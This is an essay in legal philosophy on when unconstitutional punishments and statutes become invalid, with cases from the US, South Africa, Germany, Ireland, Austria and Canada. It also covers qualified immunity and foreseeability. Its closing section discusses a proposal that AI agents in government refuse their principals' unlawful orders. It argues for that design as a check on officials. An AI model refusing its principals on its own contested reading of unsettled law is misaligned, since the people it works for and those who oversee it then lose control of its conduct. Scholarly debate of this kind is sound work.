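Henry Montgomery was 17 in 1963, when he killed Charles Hurt, a deputy sheriff in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana. After a retrial, the jury's verdict carried an automatic sentence of life without parole, so he had no chance to argue that his youth called for a lesser sentence. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), nearly 50 years after his arrest, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such automatic sentences for juveniles are cruel and unusual. Louisiana's courts refused to apply *Miller* to Montgomery, whose sentence had been final for decades.

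The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three, in *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016). Justice Anthony Kennedy explained why finality protects some convictions but not others. An unfair procedure raises the risk of a mistaken verdict, but the defendant may still be guilty and his imprisonment may still be lawful. If the Constitution forbids the punishment itself, even the most careful trial cannot make it lawful. Kennedy relied on *Ex parte Siebold* (1880), in which the Court had called a conviction under an unconstitutional law "illegal and void" even if no ordinary appeal was available. He added that there is no "grandfather clause" for punishments that the Constitution forbids.

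In Kennedy's view, the sentence was void even though it had become final before any court condemned it. By the same reasoning, a sentence of eight lashes with the strap would already have been void when the warden imposed it. Prison discipline raises different procedural questions from a criminal sentence, but the reasoning about forbidden punishments applies to both. Kennedy's argument differs from the one in *Danforth* because *Miller* depended on a judgment about what children deserve. This makes his argument the best American evidence that courts treat a moral clause as having legal effect before the first ruling.

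But Montgomery was still in prison when he won, so the Court could have ordered relief on the ground that keeping him there without any prospect of parole violated the Constitution in 2016, even if the sentence had been lawful when he received it. Kennedy suggested that Louisiana could remedy the violation by making such prisoners eligible for parole, which changes the rest of the sentence but does not undo the years already served. (Montgomery left prison on parole in 2021, aged 75.) A whipping is over in minutes, which leaves no remaining punishment for a court to stop. A rule that states may not continue a forbidden punishment would help a man still awaiting a whipping, but it would not settle whether Jackson's eight lashes were unlawful when he received them.

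Kennedy went further than that narrower reading by calling the penalty itself void, but he did not say when it became void. As with the executions before *Roper*, the date depends on whether "cruel" refers to present standards of decency or to a fixed moral property. The Court did not need to decide, because Montgomery won under either meaning.

Scalia had insisted in the truck case that the Constitution does not change. Yet in his *Montgomery* dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court, he argued that a state court need apply only "the law as it existed" when a conviction became final, and that anything more is "a matter of grace". The two positions are consistent if he meant the law as courts then understood it. On that reading, a prisoner might have no right to have his case reopened even though the earlier courts had misread the Constitution. A phrase like "the law as it existed" therefore proves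 little, because lawyers use it both for what the law was and for what judges had so far said it was.

*Edwards* dealt only with rules of procedure and left *Montgomery* in place. A few weeks earlier, in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Court had read *Miller* narrowly, holding that a judge need not find a juvenile permanently incorrigible before imposing life without parole. It did not change the rule for forbidden punishments.

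### Void from the start, with exceptions

In *Ferreira v Levin* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court considered a company law that required directors of a bankrupt company to answer questions on oath and let prosecutors later use their answers against them. The statute was older than the country's interim Constitution, which took effect on 27 April 1994. Justice Laurie Ackermann held that a law is objectively valid or invalid, depending on whether it conflicts with the Constitution. He wrote that the Court's order "does not invalidate the law; it merely declares it to be invalid". On this view, an older law that conflicted with the Constitution became invalid on the day the Constitution took effect, even if no court settled the question until years later.

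The interim Constitution limited the practical effect of this doctrine. Unless the Court ordered otherwise, a declaration that an older law was invalid did not undo what people had already done under it. The present Constitution, which replaced it in 1997, lets courts make any order that is "just and equitable", including one that limits a declaration's retroactive effect or suspends the declaration while the legislature corrects the defect. When the Court struck down the crime of sodomy in 1998, for example, it reopened convictions only if the conduct took place after April 1994 and either the case was still open or an appeal court agreed to hear a late appeal.

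When a statute conflicts with Germany's Basic Law, the Federal Constitutional Court normally declares it void, and lawyers treat it as void from the moment the conflict arose. In 2006 the Court declared void a provision of an aviation security statute that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because killing the innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their human dignity. If a minister had given such an order in 2005, he could not later have relied on the statute as valid authority.

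The law governing the Court sets out what happens to earlier judgments based on a void statute. Someone with a final criminal conviction can seek a new trial. Other final decisions stand but can no longer be enforced, so a person who has already paid under one cannot recover the money, while a person who has not yet paid can refuse. The statute was still void for both. The Court can also declare a statute merely "incompatible" with the Basic Law and let it apply for a limited time, usually because striking it down immediately would do more harm.

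A 1935 Irish statute made it a crime to have sex with a girl under 15, with no defence for a man who honestly believed she was older. In May 2006 the Supreme Court held that the lack of this defence made the offence unconstitutional. The 1937 Constitution had kept earlier statutes in force only so far as they were consistent with it, so on the strict view the offence had not existed since 1937. A man known as A, who had pleaded guilty in 2004 to having sex with a 12-year-old girl, then won his release in the High Court.

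Three days later the Supreme Court sent him back to prison. In *A v Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* (2006), Chief Justice John Murray distinguished the invalidity of a statute from its consequences for cases that had already ended. He said a final conviction should count as lawful if the state had relied on the statute in good faith and the accused had not challenged it in time, except in extreme cases of injustice. A had never claimed to be mistaken about the girl's age, so the defence of mistake, which the statute wrongly excluded, would not have helped him.

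The American and Irish courts began with similar principles but differed on final convictions under void statutes. Under *Siebold* such a conviction is void, while under *A* it generally stands. Both courts regarded the statutes as invalid before the ruling, so the date of invalidity cannot explain the difference. They differed because the Irish judges gave more weight to finality.

### Rulings for the future

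The Austrian Constitutional Court, which follows Kelsen's model, annuls unconstitutional statutes. An annulment usually takes effect when the government publishes it, but the Court may set a later date, up to 18 months ahead. The old statute still governs earlier events, except in the case that led to the annulment. Without that exception, people would have little reason to challenge a statute, because a successful challenge would not help them in their own case. The Court can also extend the exception to other cases.

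In December 2020 the Austrian Court held that the country's complete ban on assisting suicide violated the right to self-determination. It annulled that part of the criminal code with effect from the end of 2021, so the ban stayed in force for another year. During that year nobody could reasonably doubt that the ban was unconstitutional, because the only court with power to decide the question had said so. Austrian law therefore allows a statute to be unconstitutional and valid at the same time.

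Canada falls between the two models. Canadian courts presume that a declaration of invalidity applies from the date the law was enacted, but they sometimes limit it to the future. The case that set out when they may do so concerned pensions for the surviving partners of same-sex couples. In *Egan* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a definition of "spouse" that excluded same-sex couples from an old-age benefit. In *M. v. H.* (1999), it rejected a similar definition in Ontario's family law. Parliament extended pensions to same-sex survivors in 2000, but only to those whose partners had died on or after 1 January 1998, and it allowed no payments for the period before the change.

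George Hislop and other survivors sued. In *Hislop et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down both restrictions but refused to order payments going back to 1985, when the Charter's equality clause took effect. The majority distinguished between declaring law that already existed, which calls for a retroactive remedy, and developing new law within the broad limits of the Constitution, which may not. To limit a remedy to the future, the Court first required a substantial change in the law. It then considered whether the government had reasonably relied on the earlier law and acted in good faith, whether the result was fair to the survivors, and whether the Court would be interfering in Parliament's decisions about public money.

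The survivors lost their claim to arrears because, on the majority's account, the law had changed in 1999. *The Court's Mulligan* (Baker 2009) reports that the judges treated it as a fact that the Constitution had not required equal benefits after *Egan*, and that this "only changed after M. v. H." This supports the view that a final court can determine the content of a moral clause for a time, even if it later decides that it was mistaken. The majority saw someone who followed *Egan* as following the law, whereas he would have been following a mistake if equality had required the pensions since 1985.

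Justice Michel Bastarache agreed with the result but rejected the reasoning. He accused his colleagues of confusing a change in judicial interpretation with a change in the Constitution. He also doubted that *Egan* had ever settled the matter, because the judges had divided closely and other decisions pointed the opposite way. He thought a court could refuse arrears on the grounds of fairness, respect for Parliament's role, and the government's good faith, without claiming that the law had changed.

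Baker sides largely with Bastarache. He points out that *M. v. H.* did not overrule *Egan*. The judges distinguished the two cases because one concerned public money and the other concerned support payments between former partners. The government then changed the definition of "spouse" in 68 statutes, which went further than the judgment required. Baker compares the majority's approach to a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot, because it lets the Court correct an error with few consequences for itself. His history casts doubt on 1999 as the date the law changed. But his objection concerns when the majority said the law changed and how much power it claimed, and it does not show that a court can never change what a moral clause requires.

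The later prosecution of Tamim Albashir and Kasra Mohsenipour shows how a ruling limited to the future affects people who broke the old law. In *Bedford* (2013), the Canadian Supreme Court held that the crime of living on the earnings of sex work was too broad, since it covered bodyguards and drivers who made sex workers safer. The Court suspended its declaration of invalidity for a year, and Parliament passed a narrower offence within that year. Albashir and Mohsenipour ran an escort business during the suspension, and the trial judge found them abusive and exploitative. Prosecutors charged them under the old offence about two years after the suspension ended.

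In *R. v. Albashir* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the defendants' convictions by seven votes to two. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis reasoned that a retroactive declaration would have defeated the purpose of the suspension, which was to protect sex workers while Parliament acted. Most prosecutions take longer than a year, so abusers could have escaped conviction by waiting for the suspension to end. The declaration therefore applied only to the future, and the offence was valid until the declaration took effect. The two dissenters thought the offence was void from the start because the Court in *Bedford* had not clearly said otherwise.

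But the majority would have treated a bodyguard differently. If prosecutors had charged him for conduct during the same year, a judge could have found that applying the offence to him violated his Charter rights and given him an individual remedy, even though the offence itself was valid. Adams draws much the same distinction between unconstitutionality and invalidity.

Canadian courts usually do not reopen final convictions, though they too treat a continuing punishment differently from a completed one. In *R. v. Bissonnette* (2022), the Supreme Court held it cruel and unusual to impose consecutive parole bans that could leave a murderer with no realistic prospect of release. It struck down the provision allowing them, with effect from its enactment in 2011. Prisoners already serving such sentences could ask for relief because their rights were still being violated.

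| System | When the measure became invalid | Who benefits | Can the court vary the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | When it conflicted with the Constitution | Anyone whose case is open; after a final conviction, people whose conduct or punishment the ruling puts beyond the state's power | Not in open cases, once the Supreme Court has applied the rule to the parties before it; states may reopen more final convictions |
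| South Africa | When it conflicted with the Constitution | The court decides, and often excludes finished cases | Yes, it can limit or suspend the declaration |
| Germany | When it conflicted with the Basic Law | Anyone whose case is open; people with final criminal convictions can seek a new trial | Yes, it can declare the law "incompatible" and let it apply for a time |
| Ireland | On enactment, or in 1937 for older statutes | Anyone whose case is open; final convictions normally stand | Yes, it can limit the consequences for past cases |
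| Canada | Usually on enactment; on a later date if the court limits its ruling to the future | Anyone whose case is open; final convictions normally stand, but prisoners may challenge a continuing violation | Yes, it can suspend the declaration or limit it to the future |
| Austria | On publication of the annulment or a later date | The party whose case led to the ruling, and others if the court includes them | Yes, it can delay the annulment or extend it to past events |

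### From legal effects to theories of law

Retroactive effect is to be expected whether judges find existing law or make new law and apply it backwards. Legislatures can also make law retroactively. When Parliament passes a tax in July and applies it from April, nobody thinks it discovered a tax that was already law in April.

The Canadian and South African courts describe similar effects in opposite terms. In *Albashir*, the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that retroactive declarations "change the law for all time" and that courts then deem a statute to have been invalid from its enactment. Lawyers use "deem" to treat something as true whether or not it was. In *Ferreira*, by contrast, Ackermann took the view that the declaration changed nothing about the statute's validity. Knowing only who went free and who got refunds would not show which court had the right description.

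Refusals of relief are no better as evidence of when an act became unlawful. Edwards stayed in prison, A went back to prison, and the Chicot County bondholders lost part of their money, but the courts did not have to find that the earlier acts had complied with the constitution. Limits on reopening cases exist for unrelated reasons. Witnesses die, records disappear, and people need to be able to rely on a dispute being over.

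The majority in *Albashir* argued that Blackstone's theory fits poorly with modern constitutional law, but it overlooked the difference between limiting the remedy for a violation and denying that a violation occurred. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the majority, listed rules that keep settled cases closed, protect officials from liability and allow courts to suspend declarations. Blackstone's followers can easily accept the first two, since they limit remedies for violations that had already occurred. A temporary suspension may also be compatible with his theory if it only postpones enforcement. A purely prospective ruling is a problem for the theory, because the Court then holds that the statute was valid until the declaration took effect.

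Some judicial statements bear on the philosophical question because they address the status of the earlier act separately from any remedy, and the court's decision depends on them. Stevens's claim in *Danforth* qualifies, since Minnesota could hardly remedy a federal violation that never happened. So does Kennedy's claim in *Montgomery* that a forbidden sentence is void. On the other side, the majority in *Hislop* relied on a change in the law as a condition for refusing arrears. These statements deserve more weight than the common remark that a court has "found" a violation, which both kinds of positivist can explain.

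Constitutional systems differ, if their judges' statements are taken at face value. South African judges treat conflict with the Constitution as enough to make a law invalid, while Austrian judges do not. Inclusive positivists can accept this difference and count only South Africa as having a moral test of validity. It is harder for Kelsen to accept, because he thought that annulment must always change a statute's legal status, whatever the court says it is doing.

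Even systems that call unconstitutional statutes void from the start restrict who may declare them void. In Germany, a judge who thinks a modern statute unconstitutional must stop the case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court. In South Africa, a lower court's order striking down an Act of Parliament has no force until the Constitutional Court confirms it. Kelsen could cite these rules in his defense, but they control who can establish invalidity with authority. They are consistent with the statute having already been invalid, just as a rule that only doctors may certify deaths is consistent with the patient having died before certification.

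An exclusive positivist can reply instead that when Ackermann calls a law objectively invalid since April 1994, he is applying a rule that South African judges have adopted for dating invalidity. On this view, no source settles whether a law is cruel or degrading until a court decides, and afterwards everyone must treat the answer as if it had been true from the start. This accounts for the results, but it treats "merely declares" as a legal fiction, although Ackermann offered it as a literal description.

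In *S v Williams*, decided in June 1995, the Constitutional Court condemned the whipping of juvenile offenders as cruel, inhuman or degrading. The two readings differ on whippings carried out after the interim Constitution took effect but before this ruling. On Ackermann's account, taken literally, the statute that authorised them was already invalid, and the officials who carried them out were doing what the Constitution forbade. On the exclusive positivist's account, the law had not yet settled whether the whippings were lawful. Either way, the interim Constitution's default rule would have left completed whippings undisturbed.

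## What people and officials are expected to foresee

Even if the South African whipping statute was already invalid before *S v Williams*, that alone does not mean the officers who acted under it deserved blame or should have paid damages. Courts often decide responsibility separately from validity, by asking what the person could have foreseen.

### Clearly established rights

An American prisoner who wants damages from a guard usually sues under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. The guard can plead qualified immunity, a defence under which an official pays damages only if he violated a right that was "clearly established" when he acted, so that a reasonable official would have known about it. A court may therefore find that a guard violated the Constitution and still dismiss the claim for damages. The defence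 does not apply to injunctions, so it would not have affected Jackson's suit.

Inclusive positivists and Dworkin can accept this as it stands. Exclusive positivists can say that the court applies new law to past conduct when it finds a violation, and that immunity protects the guard from the consequences. On their reading, a right is clearly established when legal sources have settled it. A better test of these views is a case in which a court finds the law clear although no earlier decision matches the facts.

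In 1995 Alabama was the only state that punished prisoners by handcuffing them to a "hitching post", a fixed horizontal bar. In May, after an argument on a chain gang, guards handcuffed Larry Hope to the bar for two hours with his arms above shoulder height, and offered him water and a bathroom break every 15 minutes. In June, after he wrestled with a guard, they handcuffed him there for about seven hours. According to Hope, he was shirtless in the sun, had water only once or twice and had no bathroom breaks. He said a guard gave water to some dogs and then kicked over the water cooler in front of him.

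A federal appeals court agreed that this treatment violated the Eighth Amendment, but gave the guards immunity because no earlier case had "materially similar" facts. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the immunity ruling by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the cruelty was arguably so obvious that the Court's general decisions on needless pain had given the guards fair warning. He also cited a 1974 appeals court decision, binding in Alabama, that condemned handcuffing prisoners to fences and cells for long periods. He noted that an Alabama regulation required guards to log offers of water and to release a prisoner who agreed to work, and that guards often ignored it. The U.S. Justice Department had also told the state's prison department to stop using the bar.

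Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, accepted that some acts are so plainly unconstitutional that a prisoner needs no matching precedent, but he denied that this was one of them. In seven earlier cases, federal trial judges in Alabama had rejected claims by prisoners handcuffed to bars, fences or a pole, and Thomas doubted that the cruelty could be obvious if so many judges had missed it. The state regulation expressly authorised the bar, and nobody had shown that the Justice Department's advice reached the guards. Two of the three defendants had taken part only in the milder incident in May.

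Stevens answered that the trial court rulings involved different facts and could not outweigh the appeals court's decisions. That explains which rulings a careful lawyer should have followed, but not how the cruelty could be obvious to a prison guard when trained judges had failed to see it. The 1974 decision therefore probably supports the result better than the claim that the cruelty was obvious.

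Under the present rule, Captain Dean would very likely have immunity for whipping Jackson. He could point to the Board's rules and Henley's refusal to ban the strap, and no appeals court had condemned anything similar. Captain Mayes would have a weaker claim to immunity, because Henley had insisted on safeguards and Mayes ignored even the prison's own. But Mayes could still argue that no binding decision had established Ernst's right, since Henley was a trial judge, and that breaking a prison rule is not in itself a constitutional violation.

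### When cruelty is warning enough

Trent Taylor, a Texas prisoner, alleged that officers kept him in two filthy cells for six days in September 2013. The first had faeces on the floor, ceiling, window and walls, and inside the tap. Taylor feared contamination and did not eat or drink for nearly four days. The second cell was extremely cold and had no bunk, and its only toilet was a clogged drain in the floor. The officers had left him without clothes, and he slept in the sewage that overflowed from the drain.

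The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that such conditions violate the Eighth Amendment. But it gave the officers immunity because no decision had clearly established that prisoners could not be held in human waste for "only six days". The judges relied mainly on a remark in *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), a later case about the Arkansas prisons, that a filthy cell might be tolerable for a few days.

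The U.S. Supreme Court set this ruling aside in *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020). In a short unsigned opinion, the justices wrote that no reasonable officer could have thought the Constitution allowed the conditions. They saw no evidence that an emergency had made the cells necessary, or that the officers could not have improved them or moved Taylor sooner. The Court cited *Hope* but no earlier case about a cell like Taylor's. It therefore went further than Stevens had, by deciding the case on the obviousness of the cruelty.

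Inclusive and exclusive positivists can both accept the result, because an exclusive positivist can say that ordinary usage and earlier decisions had already settled the case of the filthy cells, as they had settled cases of torture.

In practice, courts treat cruelty as obvious when they think reasonable officials could not disagree about it. Unfortunately, this means that the more widely officials share a cruel practice, the more easily each can claim he could not have known it was unlawful. The hitching post was vulnerable to legal challenge partly because only Alabama used it. Whipping was just as painful when many states allowed it, but a captain who used the strap then could have cited those states in his defense.

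### Rulings that may never come

In a separate opinion in *Taylor* (available on FindLaw), Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the Court need not have taken the case. He wrote that the Fifth Circuit had already held the conditions unconstitutional, so officers in its region now had notice and would not get immunity next time. A decision in favour of the officers can therefore still be the first ruling that conduct is unconstitutional, but only if the judges decide whether a violation occurred, which they have not had to do since 2009.

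In 2002, Afton Callahan let an informant into his trailer home in Utah and sold him methamphetamine. When the informant signalled, police officers entered without a warrant. Several courts had already held that someone who lets in an undercover officer or informant also consents, in effect, to the entry of the police that person summons. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously gave the officers immunity because they were entitled to rely on those decisions, even though their own federal appeals court had not yet ruled on the question. The Court did not decide whether the entry was constitutional, and it held that lower courts could also grant immunity without deciding whether an official's conduct was constitutional.

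Eight years earlier, in *Saucier v. Katz*, the Court had required judges to decide first whether an official had violated the Constitution, because it feared that constitutional law would otherwise stagnate. In *Pearson* it made that sequence optional. Alito, who wrote the opinion, thought judges were spending too much effort on hard questions that did not affect the outcome, sometimes after poor argument from the parties. He also worried about officials who win on immunity but lose on the constitutional question. They may have no right to appeal, and would then have to either abandon a practice that a higher court might have approved or continue it and risk new lawsuits.

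The law can stay unclear indefinitely if courts skip the question of whether the conduct was unconstitutional. Suppose a prison introduces a punishment that is cruel but not obviously so. A prisoner sues for damages, and the court dismisses his claim because no earlier ruling condemned the punishment. A second prisoner then sues and loses for the same reason, since the first court never decided whether the punishment was constitutional.

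Alito thought this danger was small because the same questions arise in criminal trials, claims against local governments and suits for injunctions, where this immunity does not apply. His argument is more convincing for police searches, which criminal courts examine constantly, than for punishments in a state prison, which seldom matter to a criminal trial. Prisoners also cannot use section 1983 to get damages from the state, and an injunction helps only someone who still faces the punishment. Jackson and the other prisoners might never have obtained the 1968 ruling if Blackmun had accepted that the Board's decision to abolish whipping ended the case.

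If no court ever rules, exclusive positivists would have to say that the law on the punishment remains unsettled for as long as the prison uses it. Inclusive positivists could call the punishment unlawful from the start, but that would do very little for a prisoner who cannot get any judge to say so.

### A husband and a parliament

European human rights law has required far more foresight from a private person. On 18 September 1990, an Englishman, S.W., forced his wife to have sex after she had told him that their marriage was over. A jury later convicted him of rape, assault and threatening to kill her, and he received five years in prison. English judges had long accepted the jurist Matthew Hale's statement, published in 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because she had consented once and for all by marrying him. In March 1991, six months after the act and a month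 before S.W.'s trial, the Court of Appeal declared in another case, *R. v. R.*, that this exemption no longer existed.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not criminal when they committed them. In *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that a man's conviction for raping his wife complied with Article 7, even though English law had traditionally exempted husbands from such charges. The court reasoned that judges may gradually clarify criminal liability as long as the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and "could reasonably be foreseen". English courts had made repeated exceptions to the exemption since 1949, for example where a judge had ordered a husband not to molest his wife, so the court considered its complete removal foreseeable.

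S.W. could have foreseen that the exemption would end more easily than when it would end. On the day before his act, the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, completed a paper recommending that the exemption be abolished. But the Commission also stated in the paper that, subject to the exceptions, a husband could not be convicted of raping his wife. Judges disagreed over the next few months. One trial judge rejected the exemption altogether in November 1990, but two others held that a 1976 statute had preserved it. A good lawyer could have warned S.W. that he might be convicted, but not that the law clearly made him guilty.

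The European judges also wrote that the "essentially debasing character of rape" was so manifest that convicting S.W. could not be arbitrary. This resembles the American reasoning about obvious cruelty, but no decision had approved a cell like Taylor's, whereas judges had said for generations that what S.W. did was not rape. He could easily have known that it was vile, and he had no expectation that deserved a court's protection. That is much of Hart's answer to the complaint of unfair surprise. But knowing that an act is vile is different from knowing that it is a particular crime, and Article 7 is supposed to protect people whose conduct was wrong but not criminal.

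Legislators get more latitude. When Joseph Power, a Canadian, was convicted of a crime in 1996, he could expect to apply for a record suspension five years after his release, which would have kept his conviction separate from other criminal records. Parliament changed the rules in 2010 and 2012 and made him permanently ineligible. He applied in 2013 without success, and says his record kept him out of the work he had trained for. Courts later declared the changes unconstitutional in other cases, and the federal government agreed that they violated the Charter. Power sued the government for damages.

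The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2024) explains that the state may have to pay damages if a law was clearly unconstitutional, or if Parliament enacted it in bad faith or as an abuse of power. The five judges in the majority thought complete immunity would shield the government from liability for even the worst violations. Two judges dissented in part, and two others would have allowed the government's appeal entirely. Law360 Canada's *No absolute immunity for government from lawsuits over unconstitutional legislation* reports that the majority called its test "a high threshold". The law firm Davies (2024) notes that a law can meet this threshold even if it is unprecedented and no court has ruled on anything like it. The decision settled only whether such claims are possible, so Power still had to prove his claim.

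| Who | What they had to foresee | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| American prison guards | A violation that precedent or obvious cruelty had put beyond reasonable dispute | They may have to pay damages |
| The husband in *S.W.* | That courts might finish removing an exemption they had been narrowing for decades | Five years in prison |
| The Canadian Parliament | That a proposed law clearly violated the Charter, even without a ruling on a similar law | The state may have to pay damages |

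S.W. had the least access to legal advice, yet he had to foresee the most and faced the heaviest penalty. This is partly defensible. Officials and legislators have to make decisions even when the law is unclear, and fear of lawsuits may stop them from doing useful things. S.W. could have avoided all risk by leaving his wife alone, and he had no legitimate interest in doing otherwise. But the same is true of some officials. Dean's superiors had other ways to punish a man for leaving okra in a field, and they would have lost little by using one.

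### May a lower court anticipate an overruling?

Lower-court judges sometimes expect a higher court to abandon a precedent, and must decide whether to wait. When Missouri tried Christopher Simmons, whose case later became *Roper*, his lawyers did not argue that his age ruled out a death sentence, because *Stanford* had held otherwise. After *Atkins*, Simmons asked the Missouri Supreme Court to find that a national consensus had also developed against executing young offenders.

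The court agreed in *State ex rel. Simmons v. Roper* (2003), by four votes to three according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Missouri Supreme Court Throws Out Juvenile Death Sentence*. Judge Laura Denvir Stith counted state laws much as Kennedy later would in *Roper*, and added that no state had lowered its minimum age below 18 since *Stanford*. She concluded that the U.S. Supreme Court "would today hold" such executions unconstitutional. Missouri objected that Simmons should have raised the point at his trial. Stith rejected this, citing among other reasons a rule that excuses a defendant whose claim was too novel for his lawyer to have had a reasonable legal basis for it. The court thus did not blame the trial lawyers for failing to foresee in the 1990s the holding it predicted in 2003.

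Lower courts in the United States may not disregard a Supreme Court precedent because they predict it will be overruled, although Holmes described law itself as a prediction of what courts will do. If a precedent directly controls a case, they must follow it, even when later decisions have undermined its reasoning, and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court. The Court applied this rule in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). In 1985 it had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. By the mid-1990s several justices had openly questioned that ruling, and the city asked a trial court to lift the order based on it. The trial court refused. The Supreme Court then overruled its 1985 decision and lifted the order, but held that the trial court had been right to refuse.

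*Stanford* directly controlled the case of a 17-year-old murderer, so Missouri's judges seem to have broken this rule. *Missouri overrules the United States Supreme Court on capital punishment for minors* (2004), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, called it astonishing that they no longer treated *Stanford* as law. The judges argued that *Stanford* had decided only that there was no consensus in 1989 against executing offenders that young. If the Eighth Amendment follows society's present standards, a court that counts again how many states reject the practice, fourteen years later, is applying *Stanford*'s test to new facts.

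This defence fails if "cruel" refers to a fixed moral property, because Missouri's judges would then have been correcting a Supreme Court mistake, which *Agostini* reserves for that Court. The judges have a better case if "cruel" depends on changing standards, but every state court could then decide for itself when standards had changed enough, and the same federal clause would protect a prisoner in Missouri but not one in Oklahoma.

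Missouri asked the justices to decide whether a lower court may depart from the Supreme Court's holding in this way. The majority in *Roper* upheld the result without answering. Justices Scalia and O'Connor each criticized the Court in dissent for failing to rebuke the Missouri judges.

In a death penalty case, a state court that follows a doubtful precedent may send a prisoner to his death before anyone reconsiders it. Virginia's highest court followed *Penry* and upheld Daryl Atkins's death sentence, and he benefited from the change in the law only because the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear his case, when it turns down nearly all such requests. By contrast, if Missouri had guessed wrong in Simmons's case, the Supreme Court could have restored his death sentence. The better course would usually be to apply the precedent but postpone the execution until the Supreme Court has had a chance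 to act, which is consistent with *Agostini* and avoids an irreversible mistake.

### Dworkin's three models

Citizens also have to decide what to do while the law is in doubt. In June 1968, six months before the ruling on the strap, Dworkin published *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* in *The New York Review of Books*. He was writing about Americans who refused to serve in Vietnam or encouraged others to refuse, many of whom believed that the draft or the war itself was unconstitutional. He considered three models of what a citizen should do when it is unclear whether a law is valid:

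- He should assume the worst and obey, while using the political process to try to change the law.
- He may follow his own judgment of what the law is until a court decides otherwise, in his case or someone else's, and must then accept the decision.
- He may follow his own judgment even after the highest court has decided against him, provided that he takes the decision into account when he works out what the law requires.

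Dworkin rejected the first model because the legal system needs people who act on their own view of the law. Their cases show judges how a rule affects the people who live under it and bring out the arguments on both sides. If everyone obeyed every doubtful statute, as that model requires, courts would have fewer chances to reject bad ones, and the law would become less just.

Dworkin rejected the second model because courts sometimes overrule their own decisions. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag, although the Jehovah's Witnesses among them thought it idolatrous. In the meantime, the Witnesses reasonably believed that no valid law required them to salute, and in 1943 the Court reversed itself and agreed. Dworkin found it hard to accept that they nevertheless had a duty to salute in 1941. He therefore chose the third model, but conceded that a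 citizen can seldom reasonably think the law is on his side once the highest court has ruled. He thought a citizen was most likely to have reasonable grounds for thinking so when the decision restricts important personal or political rights, since the Court is readiest to overrule such decisions.

Dworkin assumes that there is already law for the citizen to judge correctly before the final ruling. An exclusive positivist would say that a draft resister who relied on an unsettled moral clause was following his conscience or predicting what a court would do. The positivist could still accept most of Dworkin's practical advice, because courts learn as much from a case brought by someone with a moral objection as from one brought by someone with a correct view of the law.

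Dworkin thought the government need not tolerate everyone who acts on a sincere legal opinion. He wrote that officials violate a black pupil's rights if they leave alone a man who blocks a schoolhouse door to keep her out. The man harms the girl by acting on his view of the Constitution, while a draft resister mostly risks his own liberty.

Dean was in a similar position to the man at the door. If he wrongly judged the strap lawful and used it, Jackson bore the pain. The whipping could produce a test case only if Jackson found a lawyer and a court willing to hear him, and after *Pearson* a court hearing a claim for damages might decline to decide whether the strap was lawful. Unlike a Witness who salutes the flag against her conscience, Dean would have given up no personal right by putting down the strap, only a power he held on behalf of the state.

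Dworkin's reasons for letting citizens act on their own judgment do not support an official who wants to use a doubtful power against someone. The official should instead follow a version of the first model and assume he lacks the power, especially if the harm is irreversible and he has a milder alternative. Eight lashes cannot be undone, whereas a prison that stops using the strap can resume if a court later approves it.

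Officials could not apply this to every doubtful power. A health officer who releases an infectious patient because the quarantine law might be invalid puts other people at risk, and a guard who refuses to separate two violent prisoners may get one of them killed. In such cases either choice endangers someone's rights, so the official has to weigh the harms and the strength of the legal doubt. Dean faced no such emergency in July 1966, since the okra had been left in the field and Jackson was not threatening anyone.

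Dean was also a subordinate carrying out a sentence the head warden had imposed. Prisons could hardly function if every officer checked whether every order was constitutional, which partly supports Marmor's view that such decisions belong to judges. But an officer can refuse to inflict pain without claiming to decide the law for anyone else. His superiors can overrule or dismiss him, and the dispute may then reach a court before anyone is hurt.

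The third model is even less suitable for an official who wants to continue after losing in court. If an Arkansas captain had kept using the strap in 1969 because he thought Blackmun was wrong, he would have defied a direct order and made each prisoner's protection depend on his own reading of the word "cruel". If the highest court had instead approved the strap, a captain could still have stopped using it on his own judgment about the Eighth Amendment, as Dworkin's citizen may after a final ruling, because the ruling would have permitted whipping without requiring it, and stopping would usually have taken nothing from the prisoners.

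## What an AI system built to follow the law should do before a ruling

Software may come to make some of the kinds of decisions that Dean and his superiors made. In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for order it. By AI agents, they mean systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. They call an agent that refuses such orders a law-following AI, and one that serves its principal without legal limits an "AI henchman".

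The proposal relies on design because punishing officials afterwards is a weak check on government. Officials often have immunity, as the officers in *Pearson* did. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that an agent built only to carry out its principal's wishes would lack the fear of prison, the concern for reputation and the personal morality that restrain human officials. A guard told to use the strap might refuse out of decency, and replacing him with such an agent would remove that check.

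The proceedings also give reasons for holding agents to the law instead of directly to moral principles. Democratic institutions make the law, people can find it in recognised sources, it is usually more precise than morality, and it has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. These advantages shrink when the law is a moral clause that no court has applied. The Eighth Amendment has democratic authority, but the word "cruel" is no more precise in a constitution than in a book of ethics, and nobody has yet used the procedure for settling the dispute.

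### Own judgment or a forecast of the courts

O'Keefe and his co-authors end their 2025 article with ten research questions. The fourth is how an agent should decide whether an action is likely to violate the law when the law is unclear.

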